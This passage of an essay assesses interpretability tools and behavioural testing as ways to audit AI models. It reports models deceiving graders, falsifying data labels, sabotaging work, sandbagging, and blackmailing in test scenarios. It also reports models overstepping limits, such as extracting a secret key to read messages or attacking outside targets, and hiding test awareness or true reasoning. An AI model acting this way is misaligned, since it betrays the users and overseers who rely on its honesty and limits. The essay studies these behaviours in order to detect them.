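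Researchers can still test whether a description corresponds to something that affects the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of Claude's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as though Claude had planned the rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, a house and cheese, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, in one case producing a line that described hunger as "like a ferocious mouse".

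This may only show that adding something mouse-like to an activation makes the model write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference as before, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

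Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model and had a verbaliser describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models. The method could help a developer see what fine-tuning has added to a model, though a real change would usually be more complicated than a single word.

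Bazzani and Mossing gave the model Qwen3-8B essays in English and asked it to identify the writers' native languages. It did better when they replaced each essay with descriptions of a few of the model's activations. The model had evidently picked up information from the essays that it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the essays. As models get better at reporting what they notice, developers may learn more by asking them, at least when the models have no reason to lie.

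### The Jacobian lens

A natural language autoencoder writes up to about 500 tokens, or fragments of text, to describe each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every activation in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes much less computation to use. To make it, they calculate how a slight change to an activation would affect the chance of each word appearing, either immediately or later in the text. They then average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a single table of numbers for each layer. Researchers multiply an activation by its layer's table to get a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce.

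The averaging matters because an activation's effect in any one prompt depends partly on what the model is writing. Over many prompts, those differences mostly cancel out, leaving what the activation generally represents.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and received fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and made up progress in the field instead. As it read the results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it had taken them for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model. The researchers also applied the lens to Marks and colleagues' misaligned model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the prompt was a multiplication problem, and neither appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. But the researchers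 knew which words to count, while an auditor would have had to notice them among more ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts are related. A list containing "user", "lie" and "harm" could reflect a plan to lie to the user or a suspicion that the user is lying. The parts of the activations that the lens can translate into words account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

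The two Anthropic tools gave different results in the Russian case. An AI agent using the lens found no words connected with Russia before "vodka", whereas the natural language autoencoder referred to Russian from the start. The lens may have missed a concept that doesn't fit into one word, or the autoencoder may have overinterpreted the activations. The faulty training data supports the autoencoder's result, since it made early cues useful to Claude, but it can't show when Claude detected them.

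Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work, reproduced many of the findings with two junior colleagues on a Qwen model, using only 25 prompts to make the lens. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he calls the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and he would like more data on how often it raises false alarms. A reader who tested a public version on a model that silently followed hints reported that the lens did only a little better than counting words in the transcript. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since built a version that discards much of the noise and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

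### Reading single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputes that view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a Qwen model with 35 billion weights ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So people might understand most of what the neurons do by studying them only when they are strongly active.

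The researchers then traced what makes each neuron active and which other parts of the network use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. For instance, one neuron responds to Colorado but also has a rare second role related to tornadoes. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model could use a description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also use the description to imitate the neuron's strong activations. When the neuron was removed, this imitation undid 73% of the damage that such an imitation could possibly undo.

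An accuracy of 95% is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also pick out 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its choices would be right. The agents passed a more demanding test when they used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard with a description that was only roughly correct.

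If the findings hold for other models, researchers will be able to study a network's neurons directly, without an autoencoder that may invent features. But a model has a very large number of neurons, and a disposition such as sycophancy probably depends on many of them. Even with an accurate description of every neuron, researchers would have to work out what the neurons do together.

### Which grade of understanding do the tools provide?

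The lowest grade of understanding is the ability to predict what a model will do, and the tools have so far added little to it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested predictions of whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Goodfire's descriptions do predict when neurons will be active, but that is far from predicting what the whole model will write.

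The middle grade is knowing which information the model uses. A natural language autoencoder alone falls slightly short of this because it describes what an activation contains, much as a probe might find ethnicity in the loan model without showing whether the model uses it. Bazzani and Mossing tested this difference by giving Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and asking whether the hint had caused its wrong answers. Their improvements to the tool helped with most tasks but not with this one. To reach the middle grade, researchers must add an experiment, such as editing "reward" to "penalty" and watching the numbers change. They can do the same with a sparse autoencoder by turning a feature up or down, if the feature is on its list.

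For the highest grade, researchers need to know the mechanism, and they can now find parts of it in particular cases. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a calculator they had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. To check this, the researchers traced how sparse autoencoder features had influenced one another. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had been active from the start and had outweighed the calculator's result.

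The Jacobian lens gives an even clearer view of a calculation. When Claude works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appear in the lens in successively later layers. Anthropic's researchers replaced 42 with 63 inside the model, which made Claude much more likely to answer 70, or 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made it much more likely to answer 133, or 63 × 2 + 7. Claude was evidently using each number in the step that followed. But swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect, so Claude must have done the first addition in some part of its activations that the lens doesn't capture.

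## Can testing from the outside do the job instead?

The third premise of the argument for looking inside a model is that tests of behaviour cannot rule out serious harm. Such tests have an advantage over tools for reading activations because they measure what the model does, which is what people care about most. They can also produce a number with a known margin of error.

### What a clean record proves

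Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and a developer runs *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is roughly *e*⁻ᵖⁿ and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

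After 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people then use the model 100 million times, the tests are compatible with anything from zero to 30,000 failures. To bring the bound down to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

A small number of test runs can easily miss a real fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task conducted by an outside evaluator, Apollo Research. At that rate, if Apollo had run the task only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

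Apollo also ran 20,000 tests in which the prompt explained what harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. The upper bound on its falsification rate in those tests is 0.015%. But the rate without the explanation was 0.17%, more than ten times as high. A bound applies only to cases like those tested, so we can learn little from it about real use unless the tests resemble real use.

It also assumes that the model behaves the same way when tested as when deployed, and that somebody notices the failures, which can be difficult. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested an Anthropic model for cheating. The flagged cases at first looked like false alarms because the model's account of its work sounded innocent. Closer inspection showed that the model had been lying about which numbers its code used.

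### Making tests resemble real use

Small differences between a test and real use can greatly change how a system behaves. The UK's AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. A developer who tested only the stricter wording would badly underestimate the risk for customers who write vaguer instructions.

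A company with millions of users can test a new model on their past conversations. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes an OpenAI study that used about 1.3 million anonymized conversations. The researchers deleted the old model's last reply, had the new model write its own, and graded the result for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, although the worst predictions were off by a factor of about 10. The method would also have revealed the only new kind of misalignment that appeared during the study period.

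This is impressive for a method that uses no knowledge of the model's internals. But it can't detect behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, and a fault just below that threshold could occur almost 500 times in 100 million messages. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will ask of a much more capable model. And outsiders don't have the private data, though they can get a rougher estimate from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

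OpenAI used a similar method before releasing Astra. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a program to imitate the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Neither model received a flag in the most severe category, for actions in a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such flags could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000.

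### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. When a model has this awareness, a clean test record may show only how it behaves in tests, and running more of the same tests won't show how it behaves elsewhere.

An experiment by peralice suggests how large the effect can be. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

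Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the team behind the Jacobian lens gave a Claude model a scenario in which it could blackmail someone. In the ordinary runs it never did so, but it mentioned in 71% of them that the situation looked like a test. After the researchers removed 28 patterns connected with test awareness from its activations, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 (7.2%). If someone had run 180 ordinary tests and applied the 3/*n* rule, they would have put the rate of blackmail at no more than 1.7%. Removing the patterns might have disturbed the model's judgement in other ways, so test awareness may not account for all of the difference.

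Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In tests by a Google team, Gemini models sometimes behaved worse, apparently because they reasoned that simulated actions didn't matter. So a developer can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

Models may even learn to recognise tests by reading about them. The digest describes an experiment in which researchers trained three open models on documents that explained how people typically design safety tests but contained no actual test questions. On one set of tests, the rate of harmful actions by one model, Nemotron, fell from 56.3% to 3.2%. But Nemotron also refused 12.3% of harmless requests, up from 4.5%, so it may simply have become more cautious. The experiment didn't include a comparison with realistic use, which might have settled the question. Another model had mixed results.

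It is easy to detect that a model has recognised a test when it says so in its chain of thought. Astra did so in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In OpenAI's more realistic replay of coding tasks, Astra mentioned a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, unless Astra also recognised tests without mentioning it.

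### Signs of awareness that a model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested without saying so. They used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations at 50 random points in each response. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness.

In 10 of 16 evaluations, Claude showed signs of being aware that it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test. The researchers ran the same check on 50 transcripts of real programming work at Anthropic. It flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

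The researchers then checked whether the measure moved when it should:

- They pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being told about a test. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure went up when they pushed towards the pattern and down when they pushed away from it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

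These checks are good evidence that the tool detects something related to awareness. But the researchers warn that the measure is relative and not calibrated, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The figure depends partly on how many points they sample. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, 50 descriptions would produce a false alarm in about 5% of transcripts, and 100 descriptions in about 10%. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading Claude's own words did, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

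Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons why an auditor shouldn't rely on asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The question may prompt the model to notice clues it had missed the first time, and a deceptive model might lie. But asking takes almost no effort, and the researchers accept that the answers might also track the model's awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's newer models show more signs of test awareness and of acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scored them. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2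 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the result fits with the drop in cheating from 34% to 7%.

As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether evaluation awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the other test results for its effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

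Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects more realistic tests to help for a while but probably to fail in the long term, as models learn to recognize them as tests. The team suggests suppressing that recognition inside the model instead, as in the blackmail experiment. If that works, outside testing will still supply the evidence, but trusting it will require a tool that works inside the model.

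### Reading the chain of thought

A model's written reasoning can explain things that its actions don't. If a model does poorly on a piece of safety research, its actions might look the same whether it made an honest mistake or held back on purpose, but its chain of thought may show which it did.

OpenAI had a second model answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model did much better when it could read Astra's reasoning than when it could see only Astra's actions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports a more worrying result from tests in which models could continue an attempt to compromise research. When Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, did continue, its output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In those cases, anyone who read only the output would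 have been misled.

This works best on hard problems, where a model needs to write down intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication. As models improve, they can do more without writing anything. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, and AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage may be about ten times as long.

Astra also controls its written reasoning much better than earlier models do. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lower case. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so the text did not show how it reached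 that answer.

OpenAI traced most of the loss of useful information to Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing, so the loss does not show that Astra normally disguises its reasoning. When its reasoning was longer, most of the gap between it and Sol disappeared. But in one set of health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

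OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. Doing so is one known way to make the text misleading, because a model penalised for suspicious-looking reasoning can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made this mistake more than once, but adds that Anthropic's risk report relies little on the chain of thought. Google DeepMind's team thinks monitoring the chain of thought may eventually stop working, because future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

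The change also makes some other results harder to interpret. OpenAI counted serious flags in the replayed coding tasks using a monitor that read the chain of thought, so part of Astra's improvement over Sol could be due to less revealing text. Tests that count actions don't have this weakness. In one, OpenAI planted a forbidden but tempting target near extremely hard hacking problems. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. So Astra probably respects restrictions better than Sol, even if the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the field needs ways of auditing models that go beyond the chain of thought.

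### Where outside methods do as well or better

Amodei compared testing a model for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. But a developer, unlike an interrogator, can return to the start of the conversation thousands of times and ask again with one word changed. The differences between the answers may reveal deceit that a single answer would not.

The Google team used this approach to learn a good deal about why Gemini models sabotaged their work in 2–3% of simulated projects, and it did so without tracing a mechanism. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the team turned the projects into fixed scenarios that it could rerun with small changes. When it removed explicit threats or made the rules clearer, sabotage almost disappeared. Most of the misbehaviour seemed to come from overeagerness, such as pursuing a stated target at the expense of unstated limits.

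Further training can reveal abilities that a model is hiding. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a serious problem for testing because a dangerous model might appear harmless. In an exercise run by AISI, neither black-box methods nor simple white-box ones could consistently tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability, but training the models on good examples of the same kind of task restored their performance. Such training requires permission to change the weights, but no understanding of them.

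Good examples might not exist for a model that is better than its supervisors. A later study described in the digest used much weaker models to provide the examples and the rewards. Imitating the weakest supervisor's examples recovered only 40% of the hidden ability on hard maths problems, and rewards alone usually taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. Imitation followed by rewards recovered 86–99%. But when the model could tell that it was in training, the same method recovered 36% on the maths problems with the weakest supervisor, so awareness can undermine this method too. Training may also improve an honest model, so better scores afterwards don't prove that the model was sandbagging.

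Sometimes the best evidence is in the training data, which an auditor can read without examining the model. That was true of the model with a hidden objective, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could also search the data from later stages of training. The agents mostly searched this later data and missed the invented research paper in the earlier text.

Outside methods also tend to find the faults that internal tools then explain. An automated test of behaviour first showed Claude Opus 4.6 ignoring the results of its tools, as it did with the rigged calculator. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (stored shortcuts in a program), but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude meant to mislead whoever graded the work. A reviewer could have found the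 macro by reading the code, and that would be enough to reject the work. The autoencoder added evidence about intent, which would matter more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with other jobs.

Release itself can be a test. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses. Then 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it. If the developer first opens the model to 1% of its customers and they use it a million times, the fault should appear about 100 times. Users in a staged release bring real tasks, which have no artificial features for the model to detect. OpenAI restricted Astra's use inside the company before making it more widely available there. It also monitors all of the model's work with tools, inside and outside the company. But the first customers are exposed to whatever goes wrong, and the method works only if the failures are visible and the damage is small enough to repair.

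### When testing is enough

Testing works well for the invoice model described earlier. The company can draw its tests at random from real invoices, the model can't tell a test from real use, and a clerk can correct a bad recommendation. If the company checks 10,000 recent invoices by hand and finds no mistakes, it can expect no more than about 3 errors in every 10,000, as long as suppliers and thieves don't change their habits. If it can tolerate that many errors, it can reasonably use the model without knowing which cues the model relies on, so the third premise is false for deployments like this one.

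Now suppose a general model runs a hospital's computer network by itself. A single bad action could shut down intensive care, so even one failure in a million uses might be too many, and showing that the rate is no higher than that would take three million tests without a failure. The developer can't run those tests in a working hospital, and a capable model might recognise a simulated one. If the model misbehaved only under some rare condition, such as a particular combination of software faults, the tests might never include that condition. Here the third premise is close to true. Testing can still lower the risk, for example by catching common faults before the model is deployed, but it can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

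Most uses of general models fall between these two, and developers can move some of them towards the safer end by making mistakes easier to notice and undo. For the rest, testing leaves a gap in the evidence, and we can't assume that looking inside the model would fill it. An uncalibrated measure of test awareness can help a developer decide how much weight to give 10,000 simulated hospital shifts, but it can't convert them into a failure rate. The model's clean record counts for more if there are few signs that it recognised the simulation. If there are many, the developer should make the simulation more realistic before running another 10,000 shifts.

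## How complete would the understanding have to be, and would it suffice?

Proving that a model has no faults seems to require understanding nearly all of it, though understanding one small piece may be enough to prove that it has one. For example, an auditor who finds a mechanism for deceiving users inside a model can switch it off and show colleagues what changes, but has nothing comparable to show if the search finds no such mechanism.

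### What a partial search can miss

On Amodei's figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the features in one model. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that these are a random sample, and that deceiving users depends on *k* features. The chance that the auditors have found none of them is

0.97ᵏ

If *k* is 1, the search has a 97% chance of missing the mechanism, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that it is absent. If *k* is 100, the chance of missing it is about 5%. Even 3% coverage could therefore turn up traces of a mechanism that is spread widely through the model.

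The auditors would also have to recognise the traces. Any model that can follow the plot of *Othello* must represent lying somehow, so finding a feature for lying proves nothing by itself. The features found are also not a random sample, because sparse autoencoders learn the features that most reduce their average error, which favours features that are often active. A feature that responds only to one rare phrase hardly affects the average, so it is likely to be among the last found. At 99.9% coverage, a model with a billion features would still have a million undiscovered ones, including many of those that respond to rare triggers.

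It also matters whether the 99.9% is a share of the features, of the variation in the activations, or of the model's behaviour. If a model sabotages its work in one conversation out of 10,000, a theory that correctly predicts what it does in 99.9% of conversations could be wrong about every act of sabotage.

### Running only the part that people understand

A commenter on Neel Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. They would then not have to prove anything about the part they left out. Ideally, the resulting model would be good enough to automate research. It might also serve as a trusted overseer while people worked on the missing 0.1%.

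In May 2025, another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers had tried to explain. More recent work looks better. Tigges and colleagues could undo most of the damage from removing a neuron by imitating it from a written description. But they replaced single neurons, and the proposal requires replacing all of them at once.

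In a third reply, a commenter questioned what "understand" means here. Suppose researchers rebuild an activation from a sparse autoencoder's features, one of which is "rabbit" at a strength of 3.07. They understand "rabbit", but the rebuilt model also uses the 3.07, and the exact number may carry information that isn't in the label. The label itself may also be slightly wrong. The commenter worried that the 99.9% would include a very long list of small rules, each sensible by itself, with unknown effects in combination. The commenter also thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could hide something harmful in the part that people believed they understood. The commenter mainly doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%, but thought the proposal might well help if they could.

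The proposal works best with a strict test of understanding, in which people rebuild the model from their descriptions alone, without copying any exact numbers that could carry over something they haven't described. But if a long task takes 1,000 steps and the rebuilt model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only 37% of the time. The missing 0.1% might also include something people want, such as the ability to recognise a rare emergency. So 99.9% coverage would not be enough by itself. The rebuilt model would be a new system, probably safer and certainly worse at its job, and people would still have to test it.

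Another commenter in the discussion thought that far less understanding would be enough. On this view, a highly capable model whose aims are nearly right will realise that its developers want them to be fully right, and that a great deal depends on it. It will then either hide its remaining faults and pass them on to its successors, or help to make those successors better. Interpretability would only have to show whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, which doesn't require a list of everything in the model. The commenter admitted that this rests on further assumptions. Measured deception could also fall because newer models are harder to read. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how much deception their tools miss in each generation, which brings them back to the original problem.

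### Nanda's case for a portfolio

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument is that a sophisticated deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want to hear, but its internal computations would be much harder to fake, so people have to examine them.

He still accepts what this says about outside tests. His complaint is that people reject those tests for being imperfect and then don't hold internal methods to the same standard. He calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", and gives six reasons why internal methods fall short too:

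- The tools miss features, and researchers misread some of the features they find.
- Nobody has an answer key for what a model is really doing, so it's hard to measure progress.
- Models seem to contain some tidy structure and a huge number of messy special-case rules. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the tidy part, but he isn't sure.
- Nobody knows how much of a model people would have to understand before they could say that it contained no mechanism for deception.
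- Most of the best results come from small or older models. Extending them will probably take a lot of AI labour, which brings errors of its own.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either kind of method will reach this for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. He allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better, because he doesn't feel able to predict what they would discover. That possibility matters more now that AI agents write and test descriptions of neurons.

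Nanda shows that both kinds of evidence have deep faults, but not that the faults are equally bad. Developers train a model on its outputs, so any pressure to look well-behaved acts directly on the outputs and usually affects the activations only as a side effect. A defender of interpretability can fairly say that this makes activations harder to fake. Nanda doesn't deny this, but he rejects the inference that activations are therefore reliable.

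He concludes that developers should use interpretability as one layer among several. The others include reading the chain of thought, editing it so that the model believes it has already ruled out being tested, and questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies. Interpretability could be worth using even if it were less accurate than these methods, as long as it missed different things.

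### When a second check helps

Suppose an outside test and an internal one each miss 10% of serious faults. If their errors are independent, the internal test misses 10% of the faults that got past the outside one, so only 1% get past both. If they always fail on the same cases, 10% still get through, and the second test has added nothing. Between these extremes, the share that gets past both is

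0.01 + 0.09 × *r*

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, which is almost four times the figure for independent tests.

A poor test can therefore be a better addition than a good one. An internal tool that misses half of all faults, but whose errors are independent of the first test's, reduces the share of faults missed from 10% to 5%. A second outside test that misses only 8% of faults reduces it only to 8% if the first test misses all of those faults too.

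Whether the tests' errors are independent depends on why each test fails. If the outside test fails because the model recognised it and behaved well, a tool that reads activations might detect the recognition, so the two tests would tend to miss different things. But if the model gives bad advice only in conversations about fishing, and the auditors never have one, both tests will fail, because the internal tool reads activations from the same conversations. The auditors would then gain more from a wider range of prompts than from another tool.

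The order of the tests matters too. Nanda suggests running a probe that takes little compute on everything, and using a more compute-intensive check, such as a language model that reads the chain of thought, only when the probe raises an alarm. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous, and the probe flags 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. The second check then has to read only about 10,000 conversations, but it never reads the 10 dangerous ones that the probe missed. If it catches 90% of the other 90, the two checks together catch 81 and miss 19. They would miss only one if both read every conversation and either could flag it. Using the second check only after an alarm reduces its workload by 99% but misses many more dangerous conversations, which might be sensible for a service with millions of users and unwise for an audit before release.

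Internal methods can also improve an outside test instead of adding a separate one. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for test awareness, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's activations to change its behaviour. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

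The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside Sonnet, and an elaborate search with sparse autoencoders did no better than one pair of prompts. This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful. But 8% may not be the true rate, because subtracting the pattern only partly suppressed the awareness and may have had side effects.

### Can anyone explain a terabyte in a paragraph?

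Nanda thinks interpretability researchers should lower their expectations. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further and argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken view of what a neural network is. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour one neuron at a time. In such complex systems, huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly, and the important patterns appear only at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott think large AI models are systems of this kind.

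They also see a conflict in what researchers want, which is an explanation detailed enough to account for a model whose weights fill terabytes and short enough for a person to keep in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if software could recognise pedestrians by simple rules, someone would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation therefore has to leave out the rare and awkward cases, where much of the danger lies.

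Their third argument is that interpretability research has a poor record. In one study, saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of a network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to something else in another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns from more than a decade of such work to be "roughly nonexistent".

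That verdict was harsh in May 2025, and evidence since then has made it harder to defend. Researchers have used internal tools to trace Claude's Russian answers to faulty training data and to expose Sonnet's hidden awareness that it was being tested. The argument about compression is stronger, but it applies only to explanations of everything a model does. A company's email archive may fill terabytes, but the question "did anyone write to this address?" has a one-word answer. Similarly, the question of whether a loan model uses ethnicity might have a short answer even if the whole model has no short description. This is harder when the answer is "no, except in some rare cases", because the explanation then has to include the exceptions.

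Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts them to change how a model behaves. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. The steering vector for Sonnet is a tool of this kind. They disagree with proponents of mechanistic interpretability about the level at which people should describe a model, and they would count a good high-level description as understanding.

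They prefer the higher level partly because a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that we can learn little from single components. Another possible explanation is that several components do the same job, and some take over when others are removed. Google DeepMind's team calls this self-repair and lists it among the obstacles to full explanation, because a researcher who removes an important part and sees no change may wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

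*The limited upside of interpretability* draws a different conclusion from the comparison with weather. An advanced AI system's behaviour depends on a long exchange with its surroundings, and there may be no shortcut for calculating where that exchange leads. In general, then, the most efficient way to predict the system would be to run it in the environment in question. Simpler, high-level models could still make some robust predictions, but only about a limited range of things. But people want the prediction so that they can avoid running a dangerous system in a working hospital. If the argument is right, it weakens the case for interpretability without making testing any safer.

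### The case for still trying to explain everything

Some researchers think the pessimists are giving up just as interpretability research begins to succeed. By August 2025, Christopher Potts thought the field's success stories were increasing fast, though he and his colleagues were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*).

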